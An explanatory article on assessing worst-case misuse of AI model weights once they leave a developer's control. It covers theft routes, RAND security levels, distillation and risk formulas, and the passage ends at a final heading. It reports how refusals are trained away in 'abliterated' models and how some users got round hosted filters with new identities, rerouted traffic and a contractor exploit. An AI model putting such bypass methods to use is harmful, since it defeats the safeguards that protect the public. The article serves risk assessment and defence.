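# Worst-case misuse scenarios for AI model weights outside the developer's control

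## What changes when a model's weights leave the developer's control?

An AI model's weights are the numbers, usually billions of them, that determine what the model does. Training sets these numbers, which are stored in a computer file. Anyone with the file and enough computing hardware can run the model, change it and give it to others without asking the developer. Developers of open-weight models publish the file for anyone to download, while developers of closed-weight models keep it and sell access to the model as a service.

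Companies, governments and independent researchers try to estimate the harm that someone could do with a model once a copy has left its developer's control. One way is to describe a bad case in detail and test whether the model could do what the case requires of it. An uncontrolled copy is a set of weights on hardware that the developer cannot monitor, restrict or switch off, and its holder is the person, group or state that has it.

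Uncontrolled copies of strong models already exist. In July 2026 the Chinese company Moonshot AI released Kimi K3, an open-weight model that came close to US frontier performance at a fraction of the cost, according to Axios' *Anthropic CEO Dario Amodei says he does not support open-weight AI ban* (2026). CBS News' *Open-weight AI models are more vulnerable to manipulation and can lack oversight* reports that Moonshot itself places K3 behind the top models of the US developers Anthropic and OpenAI.

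### Running a model and changing it

To run a model, a computer loads the weights into its processors' memory and converts the user's text into numbers. It combines those numbers with the weights, layer after layer, until it has a probability for every fragment of text that could come next. It picks one fragment, adds it to the text and repeats the calculation. Each loaded, working copy of the model is called a running instance. One stored file can supply as many running instances as the holder has hardware for, and none of the calculations require a connection to the developer.

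Training a model takes very large resources, as Özcan, Petropoulos and Reddel (2025) stress in *Beyond the Binary*, but whoever holds the weights gets the trained model without spending those resources. Running the largest open-weight models still takes substantial computing power and expertise, so Tse, Galeev and colleagues (2026), in *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework*, expect the danger from frontier models to concentrate among well-resourced actors. Their framework was produced jointly by Concordia AI, a social enterprise for AI safety, and Z.AI, a Chinese developer that publishes open models.

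Fine-tuning means training a finished model a little more. Someone collects examples of the behaviour they want, and an algorithm adjusts the weights to bring the model's output closer to those examples. A clinic might do this to get better summaries of its records. Someone else might choose examples in which the model complies with requests it used to refuse. Fine-tuning that aims to stop refusals or raise dangerous capabilities is called malicious fine-tuning, and assessors do it themselves as a test. Özcan and colleagues describe the cost and effort of altering a model's outputs this way as "minimal". Fine-tuning can also weaken a model's safety behaviour by accident. Tse and colleagues cite research in which ordinary, harmless training data had this effect.

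### Safeguards in the weights and safeguards around them

The developer trains some safeguards into the weights, chiefly a tendency to refuse dangerous requests. These stay with the weights when they are copied, although whoever has the weights can try to remove them, and how well they resist removal has to be tested. The other safeguards are part of the service that the developer runs around the model.

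| Safeguard | Where it sits | What happens with an uncontrolled copy |
|---|---|---|
| Refusal of dangerous requests | In the weights | It travels with the file, and the holder can try to train it away |
| Checks on accounts, identity and location | In the service | Gone |
| Filters that screen requests and answers | In separate software beside the model | Gone, unless the holder chooses to run them |
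| Monitoring and investigation | In the developer's logs and staff | Gone |
| Account bans | In the service | Gone |
| Fixes for newly found weaknesses | In the service, for all users at once | They reach only the holders who install them |
| Withdrawal of the model | In the service | Gone |

A set of cases from September 2026 illustrates the table. Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026) describes five instances of scientists using its Claude models in ways that could have supported biological weapons development. Anthropic does not assert that any of them intended harm. According to The New York Times' *Anthropic says it blocked possible efforts to build biological weapons*, the company also withheld the names of institutions and countries, partly because it was uncertain about the researchers' aims. Outsiders therefore have little way to check the account.

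One case began in May 2026, when a filter blocked a request for help with a grant application for gain-of-function research on the chikungunya virus. Such research alters an organism to give it a new or stronger property. The work was planned at a military research institute. Anthropic's staff investigated and found a platform that served dozens of life scientists in regions where Anthropic does not offer its models. The platform sent its traffic through American servers. Anthropic banned the accounts and informed the affected AI companies and government authorities. In another case, a researcher spent several weeks planning avian influenza experiments with Claude. Filters on the stronger models restricted the researcher to two of the weakest models, which Anthropic judged to have given limited help.

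If the same scientists had downloaded a model of equal ability, no filter would have screened the grant application unless they had installed one, and the only logs would have been their own. The developer could not have banned their account or moved the influenza work to a weaker model, and would not have learned that either project existed. CBS News draws the same contrast and attributes the discovery partly to Claude running on a system that Anthropic oversees.

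A developer's control over a hosted model is also imperfect, though. The operator of the chikungunya platform was back within days, and later used new identities and turned to more permissive models for prompts that Claude would refuse. In a third case, a reseller's customer had Claude Opus 5 draft a whole grant application on orthopoxviruses, the family that includes smallpox, in about an hour, and no filter stopped it. Two projects on venoms and toxins also went largely unhindered, because the filter was meant to keep novices away from known weapons of catastrophic effect. Anthropic banned the accounts behind those two projects for using Claude from unsupported regions. So a hosted service gives the developer a record and repeated chances to act, some of which it will miss. Anthropic's *System Trust and Reporting* shows action on a large scale, with 11.4 million accounts banned from January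 to June 2026 for violations of every kind.

Bans also work only on the developer's own service. A defence researcher in China used Claude to build targeting software for electronic warfare and ran a second model alongside it on an internal network. Anthropic banned the linked Claude accounts, but this could not have affected the self-hosted model.

A developer can also switch a hosted model off. On 12 June 2026, the US government applied export controls to Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5 that required Anthropic to keep foreign nationals from using them, and the company suspended both models for everyone, The Free Press Journal reported. The government lifted the controls on 30 June, after Fable 5 had been offline for 18 days, according to Axios' *Trump administration lifts restrictions on Anthropic's Fable 5* (2026). Customers could not keep using the models during the suspension because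 they had no copies of their own. A similar order against Kimi K3 could close Moonshot's own service, but every downloaded copy would keep running.

### How copies get out

Open release is the simplest route and the only one the developer chooses. The weights become available to everyone on a known date. Before then, the developer can test the model, train in whatever safeguards it has, or hold back the release.

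Developers of closed models have to guard against theft, in which an intruder breaks into the systems of the developer, or of a company that hosts the model, and copies the weights. Nvidia's *Open Weights and American AI Leadership* (2026), an industry letter supporting open weights, notes that closed models "can be breached". How skilled the intruder must be depends on the developer's security. The thief may have reason to keep the copy secret, so the developer may not know about the theft. The stolen weights could also be from an internal version that the developer never prepared for the public, with weaker refusals or none.

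An employee with access can leak the weights without a break-in, and so can someone at a partner the developer has trusted with a copy, such as a cloud provider or an outside testing group. If the leaker posts the file publicly, the result is close to an open release, but without the developer's usual preparation. Passing the file to a single buyer is more like theft.

Placing weights in a foreign data centre is the least clear-cut way to lose control of them, because the developer may still run the service there with all its filters and logs. The developer loses control if the data centre's operator or the local government copies the weights, or seizes the machines and shuts the developer out. An assessor has to judge how likely that is, and what the new holder could do with the hardware that came with the weights.

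### Distillation yields an imitation

A developer can lose something of value even while its weights remain under its control. In distillation, engineers ask a strong "teacher" model many questions and train a "student" model to produce similar answers. Anthropic's *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (2026) describes the technique as widely used and legitimate, since developers distil their own models into smaller, cheaper versions. The dispute is about covertly distilling a competitor's model.

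In the best-known allegation, made in a letter to two US senators on 10 June 2026, Anthropic said that operators affiliated with the Chinese company Alibaba had generated more than 28.8 million exchanges with Claude through almost 25,000 fraudulent accounts between 22 April and 5 June. Alibaba did not immediately respond to a request for comment, according to a news report carried by Euronext. In September, Anthropic reported over 151 million exchanges for May to July. The two periods overlap, so adding the figures could count some exchanges twice. Anthropic said that each request included a fixed instruction that made Claude write out its reasoning before answering, and that the transcripts helped train Alibaba's Qwen models.

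In September, three US security agencies made similar accusations against six Chinese companies, including Alibaba and Z.AI, as reported in Defense One's *China is trying to steal US AI models' secrets, intel agencies warn* (2026). China's Ministry of Commerce had already denied that Chinese companies distilled US models. Its statement, summarized in CSET's *Ministry of Commerce Press Spokesperson Answers Reporter's Question*, responded to the charge against Moonshot and did not specifically address Alibaba.

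Even if every allegation is true, Alibaba did not obtain Claude's weights this way. Kevin Wolf, a former US export control official, told Fortune (2026) that querying a model through its programming interface "is not exporting the model". The student model has its own weights and tends to perform worse than the teacher. In a memorandum that Asia Times quoted in April 2026, the White House acknowledged that models from such campaigns "do not replicate the full performance of the original". Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, thinks distillation can still bring Chinese developers within a few months of the US frontier.

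Risk assessors could apply tests of Claude to a stolen copy, because it would have exactly the same abilities, but they need to test a distilled model separately. The stolen copy would also keep the refusals Claude was trained to make, whereas Anthropic says its safeguards do not carry over to a distilled model. In Anthropic's own research, distillation from a frontier model could help the distilled model towards dangerous biological or cyber capabilities even when the exchanges used to train it contained little about those subjects. Anthropic has a commercial interest in how seriously governments take distillation, so independent replication of that finding would be useful. If the distilled model's developer publishes its weights, anyone who downloads them has a copy outside that developer's control, but Anthropic still controls Claude's weights.

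### Why nobody can undo a release

People on both sides of the open-weights debate accept that release is permanent. In a July 2026 post for Anthropic, Amodei wrote that released weights "cannot be withdrawn". Days earlier, the industry letter urging Washington not to restrict open models had conceded that released weights are beyond the developer's control and that modified versions are hard to trace or reverse.

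A copy of a model's weights is as good as the original, costs almost nothing to make and works without the website it came from. If a developer deletes its download page, the copies on other people's machines keep working and can be copied again. Altered versions spread the same way. Once one skilled person removes a model's refusals and publishes the result, others can use it without knowing how to remove the refusals themselves. CBS News reported that Hugging Face, a popular site for sharing models, lists more than 8,000 models under the search term "abliterated", a word for models whose refusals someone has removed.

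Legal restrictions don't make up for the developer's loss of control. A licence can forbid harmful uses, but the developer can enforce it only if it knows who holds the weights and a court can reach them. Özcan and colleagues give the example of Meta, whose open-weight models were allegedly used for Chinese military purposes despite an explicit ban in the licence.

Tse and colleagues call release "one-directional" because a developer can never close a model once it has been opened, whereas a developer that delays can still release later. The threat can also grow after release, since anyone holding the weights can apply newer fine-tuning methods and software to them. Anthropic could use what it learned from the biology cases to improve the filters around its hosted models. But the developer of a downloaded model has to get the assessment right before release, which is why Tse and colleagues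 want the capability levels that trigger precautions set more conservatively for open-weight models.

Özcan and colleagues acknowledged in July 2025 that widespread catastrophic misuse of open-weight models had not occurred, but warned against taking this as evidence of safety. That warning is slightly too strong, because years without a disaster after release are some evidence. They are weaker evidence for a downloaded model than for a hosted one, though, because a hosted model's provider can monitor its use. If the chikungunya project had used a downloaded model, its absence from company reports would have been no evidence that it hadn't happened.

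### Worst cases, bounds and two ways of counting risk

Anyone assessing misuse before it happens has to decide how pessimistic to be. A worst-case scenario describes misuse with each uncertain factor, such as the skill, money or hardware of whoever holds the weights, set at the harmful end of the range the assessor considers credible. That range is a judgement, so actual misuse could be worse.

An upper bound is a stronger claim, because the assessor can show that the true quantity does not exceed it under stated assumptions. If a holder's hardware has room for only ten running instances of a model, then ten is an upper bound on how many the holder can run at once, as long as the assumptions about the hardware and the model's size hold. Even a pessimistic guess that the holder will probably acquire hardware for ten instances does not establish an upper bound.

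Absolute risk is the total risk from what a model makes possible, whatever else is available. Marginal risk is the risk the model adds to what existing models and tools already make possible. Suppose a group has a 10% chance of completing a harmful project with existing tools and a 12% chance with a new model. The absolute risk is 12%, and the marginal risk is two percentage points. If an equally capable model were already public, the new model's marginal risk could be close to zero while its absolute risk stayed at 12%. Assessors disagree about whether to base release decisions on absolute or marginal risk.

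## Who could steal the weights of a closed model?

A worst-case scenario for a closed model has to start with someone obtaining the weights. Who could plausibly steal them depends on how well the developer protects them. The usual measure of that protection is a scale of five security levels for model weights, published by RAND (2024), a US research organisation.

### Five kinds of attacker, five levels of security

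RAND interviewed 32 experts, including government security specialists and senior staff at leading AI companies. It listed 38 distinct routes towards the weights, or attack vectors, in nine categories. Some go through software, others through employees, suppliers or the building. Attackers have already used the vast majority of them somewhere. The list includes distillation, which yields only an imitation of the model, so fewer than 38 of the routes could produce an exact copy.

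RAND then sorted attackers into five classes of "operational capacity" (OC) by the people, time and money behind a single operation. A system at a given security level (SL) should withstand attackers in the OC class with the same number.

| Attacker class | Rough size of one operation | Who it includes | Level meant to withstand it |
|---|---|---|---|
| OC1 | One person with limited expertise, several days, up to $1,000 | Hobbyists | SL1 |
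| OC2 | One capable professional, several weeks, up to $10,000 | Many individual professional hackers | SL2 |
| OC3 | Ten experienced professionals, several months, up to $1 million; or an insider with fewer resources but real access | Crime syndicates, well-resourced terrorist groups, industrial spies, disgruntled employees | SL3 |
| OC4 | 100 specialists, a year, up to $10 million, with state resources | Many intelligence agencies and state-sponsored groups | SL4 |
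| OC5 | 1,000 specialists with skills years ahead of public knowledge, several years, up to $1 billion | The few operations that the most capable states care about most | SL5 |

RAND words its security levels cautiously. A system at SL3 "can likely thwart" the attackers it is meant to stop, and one at SL5 "could plausibly be claimed to thwart most" of its attackers. So reaching a level doesn't guarantee that those attackers will fail. Repeated attempts also raise the risk of theft. If one operation has a 5% chance of success, ten independent ones have about a 40% chance of at least one success.

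To build the levels, RAND asked experts to score, from 1 to 5, how likely a single operation of each class was to succeed with each vector against an average technology company with only commonplace defences. RAND generally put a protective measure into the lowest level whose attackers scored above 1 on the matching vector, then adjusted the result in further rounds with the experts. Eight vectors were probably out of reach for OC1 to OC3 but feasible for states. A company that has defended itself only against criminals may therefore have no defence against those eight.

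Each level includes all the requirements of the levels below it. SL3 requires two independent layers of security, SL4 four and SL5 eight. RAND wrote in 2024 that SL5 was "currently not possible" and that reaching it would probably require help from national security agencies.

The experts largely agreed on SL1 and SL2 but disagreed deeply about the higher levels. Some thought the SL3 measures would stop every attacker, while others thought no system could seriously hinder an OC5 operation. A claim to have reached SL4 would therefore be harder to interpret than a claim to have reached SL2. RAND's analysis of state attackers mostly assumes a foreign state working in secret. A developer would find it much harder to protect its weights from its own government if that government were willing to use its powers at home.

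### Stealing the know-how as well

In *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights*, Brass-Gershovich, Steratore and colleagues (2026) applied the same five attacker classes to algorithmic insights, the techniques and design know-how that make AI systems better or cheaper, such as a new training method. With the help of 20 experts, the RAND team listed 44 attack vectors, six of them new. It also defined five security levels for insights, separate from those for weights, so a company could be at level four for its weights and level two for its insights.

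Insights are harder to protect than weights, which are one very large file that a company can keep on a few guarded servers. An insight may be short enough to pass on in a conversation, and it also exists in documents, code and the memories of former employees. The experts judged that even amateurs could use several routes to theft, mainly because people inside the company make mistakes.

A thief can use stolen weights at once, but needs hardware, data and engineers to apply a developer's unpublished methods. A state might have all of these, steal both the weights and the methods, and use the methods to improve the model. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues point out that techniques applied after the main training are often cheap and can greatly increase a model's capabilities. An assessor who tests a model only with publicly known methods could therefore underestimate the capabilities such a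 thief would get from it.

### Where OpenAI and Anthropic stand

On 4 December 2026 the Financial Times reported that security reviews placed OpenAI and Anthropic at or just below SL3. The newspaper cited two people familiar with the matter, and Reuters could not independently verify the report, according to Daily Sabah's *OpenAI, Anthropic models vulnerable to state-backed hackers*.

Brianna Rosen, who used to work for the White House National Security Council and has examined how OpenAI and Anthropic protect their models, said the companies were "not even fully at Rand SL-3", as quoted in Gupta's *OpenAI and Anthropic systems vulnerable to Chinese and other government hackers*. She said stronger protection would mean isolating systems from outside networks, tightening control over suppliers and limiting employees' access, all of which could slow the development of new models. Anne Neuberger,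 a former US deputy national security adviser, thought the government should require the companies to do "a lot more".

The Greek news site Newsit published replies from both companies. Anthropic accepted that it needs to invest more against advanced state threats, and said that protecting the strongest models is a matter of national security and that companies and governments must cooperate on it. OpenAI said that model security is one of its main priorities and that it has many layers of protection, some of which use AI.

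Anthropic also objected that RAND did the assessments without access to the company's internal systems, according to Faisal (2026), in *OpenAI and Anthropic 'Highly Vulnerable' to Nation-State Hackers, Security Reviews Warn*. Faisal writes for a small technology site, so this report needs better confirmation. The objection is reasonable because an outsider can miss confidential defences, but an outsider can also miss weaknesses, so security could be worse than the reviews suggest.

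Anthropic's own statements support a similar conclusion. In May 2025, Anthropic said the weight security it introduced with Claude Opus 4 protected against non-state threats. Gupta and Faisal both report that Anthropic conceded in its August 2026 risk report that this protection was not sufficient against sophisticated insiders or state hackers using advanced methods. The company added that no leading developer had reached that standard. RAND's SL3 is supposed to cover insiders, up to and including a senior member of the research team. Anthropic may therefore fall below SL3 because of sophisticated insiders alone, depending on whom it counts as sophisticated.

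Gupta and Faisal both say that this level of protection keeps out cybercriminals. That is true for a developer that has fully reached SL3, but RAND's scale doesn't support the claim for one slightly below it, so an assessor should still count crime syndicates among that developer's possible thieves.

The gap will probably last for years. *AI companies are not on track to secure model weights* earlier estimated that most AI companies were at SL2 to SL3 and that reaching SL5 could take five years of research and development.

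### Why few thefts are known

By 2024, RAND knew of one, or arguably two, irreversible leaks of models that were among the most capable of their time. It cited press reports about a Meta language model in March 2023 and a model from the French developer Mistral in January 2024. People learned of both leaks because copies appeared online.

An intruder can also use a model without taking its weights. In April 2026, Anthropic learned from an outside tip that contractors at data-labelling companies had exploited a flaw to get into models outside their assigned work (The Next Web, *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off*). One was Mythos Preview, among Anthropic's most capable models, which was running without the filters that block dangerous biology requests. The contractors' route had been open for several weeks before Anthropic learned of it. Anthropic then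 contained the problem within 90 minutes, and nobody took any weights.

An assessor can learn less from the short list of known leaks than from a similar list for most other kinds of theft, because copying weights leaves the original file in place and the service running. The developer finds out about the theft only if it sees the copying in its logs, someone talks, or the thief does something visible with the model. RAND notes that most advanced intrusions go on for years before anyone discovers them. Many of the national security experts it interviewed said that the vast majority of the well-resourced state attacks they knew of had never become public.

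At least one AI company seems to have reasoned badly about the risk of theft. According to Gladstone AI, a firm that had assessed AI risks for the US State Department, a security official at a leading lab told an employee not to worry about Chinese theft because no model resembling the lab's work had appeared in China (Washington Times, 2024). Gladstone's founders were perplexed that anyone would expect a spy agency to reveal what it had stolen. The story is second-hand, but their criticism is right.

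How much a lack of news about a theft should reassure an assessor depends on what the thief would do with the weights. As a hypothetical example, suppose an assessor starts with a 20% chance that someone stole a model's weights last year. If the thief would have published them, the public would have heard about it perhaps 95% of the time, so a year without news lowers the estimate to about 1%. If the thief was a state whose thefts come to light only 10% of the time, the estimate falls only to about 18%.

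A developer that knows where every copy of its weights is and records all access to them has better evidence about whether they have been stolen than one that merely hasn't seen a model that resembles its own. The weights of the largest models take up terabytes, and moving that much data out of a building or network gives the developer a chance to notice.

### Turning a security level into a scenario

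An assessor can use the developer's security level to decide which thieves a scenario should include. If the developer is at SL3, the scenario should include at least a state. If the developer is below SL3, it should also include crime syndicates and insiders. The assessor then assumes the theft has succeeded and asks what the thief could do next.

It helps to estimate the chance of theft separately from the chance that a theft leads to serious harm. Suppose the first is 5% and the second is 10%. The combined chance is 0.5%, but that figure alone doesn't show whether the developer should spend its next dollar on guarding the weights or on making the model less useful to a thief.

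RAND's classes measure the ability to steal weights, not the ability to misuse them. A disgruntled researcher may be able to steal the weights but lack the hardware to run them, while a state may already have both the hardware and the engineers. A thief also needs to know the model's architecture, the structure into which the weights fit. RAND considers the architecture harder to protect than the weights and says a thief might work it out from the weights, so an assessor shouldn't assume that a thief will lack it.

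The assessor also has to decide which version to assume the thief takes. A developer's strongest model may be one that only its staff use. *Closing the AI Security Gap* argues that such internal models should have security strong enough to defeat OC4 attackers. Until they have it, a cautious assessor assumes that a state takes the most capable version in storage, even if the developer has tested only the public one for misuse. An otherwise well-guarded company can also lose its model through a forgotten copy on a less secure machine.

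### A thief who keeps it, sells it or publishes it

If a state's intelligence service stole the weights, it would have good reasons to tell nobody, since publicity would alert the developer and could expose how its agents broke in. It would be the only thief holding the weights, but it would have data centres, engineers and time. If the theft stayed secret, the developer would not know to warn anyone. The worst case here is prolonged use by experts against people who are not expecting it.

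The stolen model will fall behind as the developer builds better ones, unless the intruders still have access and steal those too. If the state already has strong models of its own, the marginal risk comes only from what the stolen model can do that they can't. The state may also fail to keep the weights secret. RAND lists several US intelligence agencies among organisations that have suffered severe breaches, and in 2017 WikiLeaks claimed to have obtained a large collection of the CIA's hacking tools. An assessor may start by assuming a single holder, but should allow for the weights spreading to others.

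A criminal group would want money, and could sell the file or rent out access to the model. Selling is the more dangerous assumption because each buyer would have a perfect copy and could resell it, so the number of holders can grow well beyond the number of original sales. The possibility of resale also gives the group a reason to keep the file and rent out access instead. Its customers would then need no hardware to run the model, and police might end the business by seizing the servers if no other copies existed.

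Selling the weights also means that the developer's security no longer limits who can get them. The theft may have taken ten professionals with a million dollars, but a group that could never have broken into the developer can buy a copy. Sales are easier to detect than a state's secret copy, though, because sellers have to find customers, and a customer may be an informer or an undercover officer.

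A thief who publishes the weights lets anyone have them for free. The motive might be a grievance, a belief that models should be free, or a wish to embarrass the company. The developer, the public, and everyone who wants a copy will probably learn of the theft quickly. The developer will not have prepared for an open release. It may have tested the model only behind its filters, and have little idea what someone could do with it after training away its refusals. It can still run that test afterwards and warn people about the results, but it can no longer withhold the model.

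A developer whose security is around SL3 should therefore test its closed models as if it were about to publish the weights. Such tests take time and money, and publication may be the least likely of these outcomes. The tests would still be worth running even if nobody ever published the weights, because the state and the criminal group's customers could also retrain the model.

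## How is a worst-case misuse scenario built?

An assessor assumes that someone has an uncontrolled copy of the model, then chooses a harm, a holder and the holder's resources. The assessor then estimates how much the modified model would contribute to the harm, which obstacles would remain and how well society could defend itself. The U.S. AI Safety Institute's *Managing Misuse Risk for Dual-Use Foundation Models* (2025), a draft guide for developers, uses the term "threat profile" for this kind of description.

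Tse and colleagues group similar considerations into four dimensions, though their framework covers only open-weight models near the frontier. The deployment environment is the setting in which the model runs, including the laws and oversight that apply there. The threat source is whoever or whatever could trigger the harm. The enabling capability is what the model can do to help cause the harm if no safeguards are added. Societal resilience is a society's ability to withstand and recover from the harm.

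### The harm and the tasks that lead to it

A broad category such as "cyber attack" is too vague to test. An assessor might narrow it to a criminal group disrupting a regional hospital network and demanding a ransom. People who run hospital networks can then say which parts of the plan would be hard. The U.S. AI Safety Institute recommends using real data, case studies or expert opinion to find gaps in a threat profile. It also notes that one capability may need several profiles, because a criminal organisation and a state would use automated searches for software flaws in different ways.

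The institute points out that harm to public safety often requires a chain of tasks, and a model may help with only some of them. In the hospital case, the group has to get into the network, reach the important systems, stay unnoticed and then cause a serious disruption. The chain doesn't include collecting the ransom, because patients suffer whether or not the hospital pays.

If the group has a 50% chance of completing each of the four tasks once it has completed the one before, its chance of completing all four is about 6%. If the model raises the chance for two of the tasks to 90%, the overall chance rises to about 20%. If the model made every task certain except staying unnoticed, the overall chance would still be only 50%. A task that the model can't help with therefore puts an upper bound on the chance of success, unless the group can find a way around it.

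Such tasks are easier to find for some harms than for others. Much of an attack on a computer network happens on computers, where a model may be able to help throughout. A biological attack also requires materials and laboratory work. The institute says existing controls on physical materials may affect the real risk substantially more than the model does.

### The holder and the holder's resources

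Tse and colleagues distinguish at least four types of people or organisations that might use a frontier open-weight model.

| Type of holder | Resources | What this holder can do alone |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary user | Ready-made software and published jailbreaks (prompts written to get round refusals) | Run the model without changing its weights |
| Skilled developer | One server and public fine-tuning tools | Fine-tune or edit the model on a small scale |
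| Professional team | Engineers who can retrain and optimise a whole system | Change the model thoroughly and build software that lets it carry out long tasks |
| Well-resourced actor | Expertise, private data, money and computing power comparable to a developer's | Extend the model's capabilities much as its developer could |

Tse and colleagues argue that how these types of actor interact matters more than what any one of them can do alone, because ordinary users can run a version of a model that a professional team has modified and published. *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* (Casper, O'Brien and colleagues, 2026) reports that modified open-weight image models have already become the most common tools for making synthetic child sexual abuse material.

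A made-up example shows how much publication can change an estimate. Suppose 100 people want a version of a model without refusals, and each has an independent 2% chance of making one. If those who succeed keep their versions private, an average of two people will have one. If those who succeed publish their versions, all 100 people can have a copy once one person succeeds, and there is an 87% chance that at least one will. The average number of people who can have a version rises from two to about 87, although nobody has become more skilled.

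The assessor shouldn't assume that every holder has the abilities of the strongest one. A state that has improved a model with secret data would have reason to keep its version to itself, so an ordinary user is limited to the best version that someone has published or will sell. For the largest models, an ordinary user may also lack the hardware and depend on someone willing to host the modified version and rent out access.

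Holders are also hard to count. Casper and colleagues report that gpt-oss-120b, an open-weight model from OpenAI, has more than three million monthly downloads from Hugging Face. This figure shows that the model is widely available, but an assessor can't use it in a scenario as the number of holders, let alone malicious ones, because one person may download a file many times and a whole company may share one download.

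### What the modified model adds

An assessor can test a hosted model as the provider intends to run it, with refusals and monitoring in place. Tse and colleagues say an open-weight model needs a harder test, because the relevant capability is what a well-resourced holder could get from it through fine-tuning. They call this the "upper envelope" of what the weights make possible. Measuring it takes experiments in which the assessor acts as a hostile holder.

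Assessors should pay particular attention to what the framework calls bottleneck capabilities, which most directly determine whether the harm can happen. If the criminal group in the hospital case already writes convincing emails but can't find its way around the network, a model that writes better emails adds little. A model that can find a route to the important systems could turn a failed attack into a successful one.

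The model's contribution also depends on the holder's hardware. With the same weights, a holder with a data centre can run more instances at once, try more approaches and let each run for longer than a holder with a single server. A scenario that omits the holder's computing power is therefore incomplete, even if the assessor has tested the model well.

Tse and colleagues want a lower capability threshold for open-weight models, to be applied to the model as released. If an assessor has already removed the refusals and fine-tuned the model for the test, applying the lower threshold to the result would count part of the same danger twice. The larger number of people who could hold the weights might still justify some extra caution.

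### Obstacles and defences

Some obstacles remain even when the model works perfectly. The holder may lack money, materials, accomplices or patience, and may be afraid of prison. In the hospital case, the network may have good monitoring, and staff may be able to restore systems from backups within a day. Monitoring lowers the chance of success, while backups reduce the harm from an attack that succeeds. An assessor should consider them separately because a hospital can have one without the other.

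Tse and colleagues' examples of societal resilience include better cybersecurity, teaching people to recognise misinformation, and checks by companies that sell synthetic DNA. They also argue that publishing weights can strengthen a society's defences, since hospitals and security firms can adapt the same model to protect themselves. Whether publication lowers the overall risk depends on whether attackers or defenders act faster. An attacker needs only one successful modification, while defenders have to find the weaknesses, fix them and get the fixes installed across thousands of organisations.

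In the framework, a model crosses a risk threshold when its deployment environment, threat sources and capability together exceed what society can absorb. The same model could therefore be acceptable in a well-prepared society and unacceptable elsewhere. A developer that publishes weights can't restrict them to well-prepared places, so a worst-case scenario should assume the defences of the weakest target that someone holding the weights could reach, which may be in another country.

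Tse and colleagues recommend combining the four dimensions through a holistic judgement rather than a formula. This lets assessors include considerations that are hard to measure, but two assessors could agree about every part of a scenario and still disagree about whether the model has crossed the threshold.

### A simple formula for the harm

Rough numbers can make such a disagreement easier to locate. One simple formula gives the expected harm that a model adds, meaning the average over many repetitions of the same situation:

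**Added harm = (holders × chance that each attempts it × chance of success with the model × harm per success) − (the same product for the same people without the model)**

The expected harm with the model is an estimate of absolute risk, and subtracting the expected harm without the model gives the marginal risk. Suppose 200 criminal groups have the model, 5% of them attack a hospital network in a given year, and each successful attack does $10 million of harm. With the 20% chance of success from the earlier example, two of the ten attacks succeed on average, and the expected harm is $20 million. Without the model, the chance of success is about 6% and the expected harm is about $6 million, so the marginal risk is about $14 million a year.

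That calculation assumes that the model doesn't change how many groups try. If the model makes the attack so much easier that 10% of groups try it, the expected harm with the model is $40 million, and the model adds about $34 million. An assessor who tests only whether attempts succeed would miss the harm from additional attempts. The U.S. AI Safety Institute accordingly tells developers to consider the motives and number of malicious actors, and whether the model would make their activity cheaper or more frequent.

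Because of the subtraction, it can be hard to tell which assumption is pessimistic. An expert group might succeed 20% of the time with the model and 18% without it, while a group of beginners goes from almost zero to 10%. The experts are more dangerous in absolute terms, but the model adds five times as much to the beginners' chances. The worst case for marginal risk can therefore involve a less skilled holder than the worst case for absolute risk. If there are several types of holder, the assessor can apply the formula to each type and add up the results.

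Expected harm also doesn't distinguish a common small disaster from a rare large one. A certain loss of $20 million and a one-in-a-thousand chance of losing $20 billion have the same average. To describe the rare disaster, the assessor has to replace the average value of each factor with a range and decide how high a value to use from that range.

### Why five cautious guesses make an extreme one

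Suppose the harm is the product of five uncertain factors, such as the number of holders, the attempts each makes, the chance of success, the damage per success and the share of damage that defences fail to prevent. If a cautious assessor sets each factor at its 90th percentile, the value it has only a 10% chance of exceeding, the resulting estimate of harm can have far less than a 10% chance of being exceeded.

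The calculation is easy if the factors are independent and each has a lognormal distribution, meaning its logarithm follows a bell curve. The lognormal is a reasonable rough choice for quantities that could be several times higher or lower than the best guess. It is only approximate for a probability, which can't exceed 100%, but it works well enough when the probabilities are small.

Taking logarithms turns the product into a sum. If every factor has the same spread, its 90th percentile lies 1.28 standard deviations above its median, and five of these distances add up to 6.41 standard deviations. But independent factors seldom all come out high together, so the standard deviation of the sum is only √5, or 2.24, times that of one factor. The cautious total is therefore 6.41 ÷ 2.24 = 2.87 of the sum's own standard deviations above its median. That is about the 99.8th percentile, which the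 true harm would exceed about once in 480 cases.

If the 90th percentile of each of the five factors is three times its median, the stacked estimate is 3⁵, or 243, times the median harm. The true 90th percentile of the harm is only about 12 times the median. To get that value, an assessor would have to set each factor at roughly its 72nd percentile.

Stacking cautious assumptions can be useful. If the resulting estimate is still tolerable, the assessor has learned something without working out the whole distribution. But it is a mistake to present a one-in-480 case as a one-in-ten case, or to add a further safety margin without noticing how much caution the figures already include.

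### When one modified copy serves many holders

The 99.8th percentile figure is correct only if the five factors are independent, meaning that a high value for one doesn't make a high value for another more likely. But one event can raise several factors at once. If a professional team publishes a modified model, for example, more people have a version that will help them, more of them try because it takes less effort, and more of those who try succeed.

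If the logarithms of every pair of factors have a correlation of 0.5, the same cautious settings put the result at about the 95th percentile. With perfect correlation, they put it at exactly the 90th. In the threefold example, a correlation of 0.5 raises the true 90th percentile from about 12 times the median to about 70 times. An assessor who wrongly assumes independence will therefore think bad outcomes are much rarer than they are.

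The holders aren't independent of one another either, so two scenarios with the same expected harm can have very different worst cases. If each of the 100 people who want a model without refusals has a 2% chance of making one and keeps the result private, an average of two people will have a copy. The average is the same if only one team in the world can make the model, with a 2% chance of succeeding and publishing it. But in that case there is a 98% chance that none of the 100 has a copy and a 2% chance that all of them do.

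Publication can also help defenders, who can download the modified version and study what it does well and where it fails, which they couldn't do with a secret copy. Any defence they find may work against everyone who relies on that version.

The cleanest way to handle the correlation between factors is probably to build two scenarios, one in which somebody publishes a modified version of the model and one in which nobody does. The assessor can then estimate the other factors separately in each. This removes much of the correlation, because publication is its main cause and is fixed within each scenario. The assessor of a popular open-weight model can treat publication as close to certain, since thousands of modified models are already in circulation. The scenario without publication is a better starting point for weights that an intelligence service has stolen and means to keep secret.

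### The theoretical maximum and the reasonable worst case

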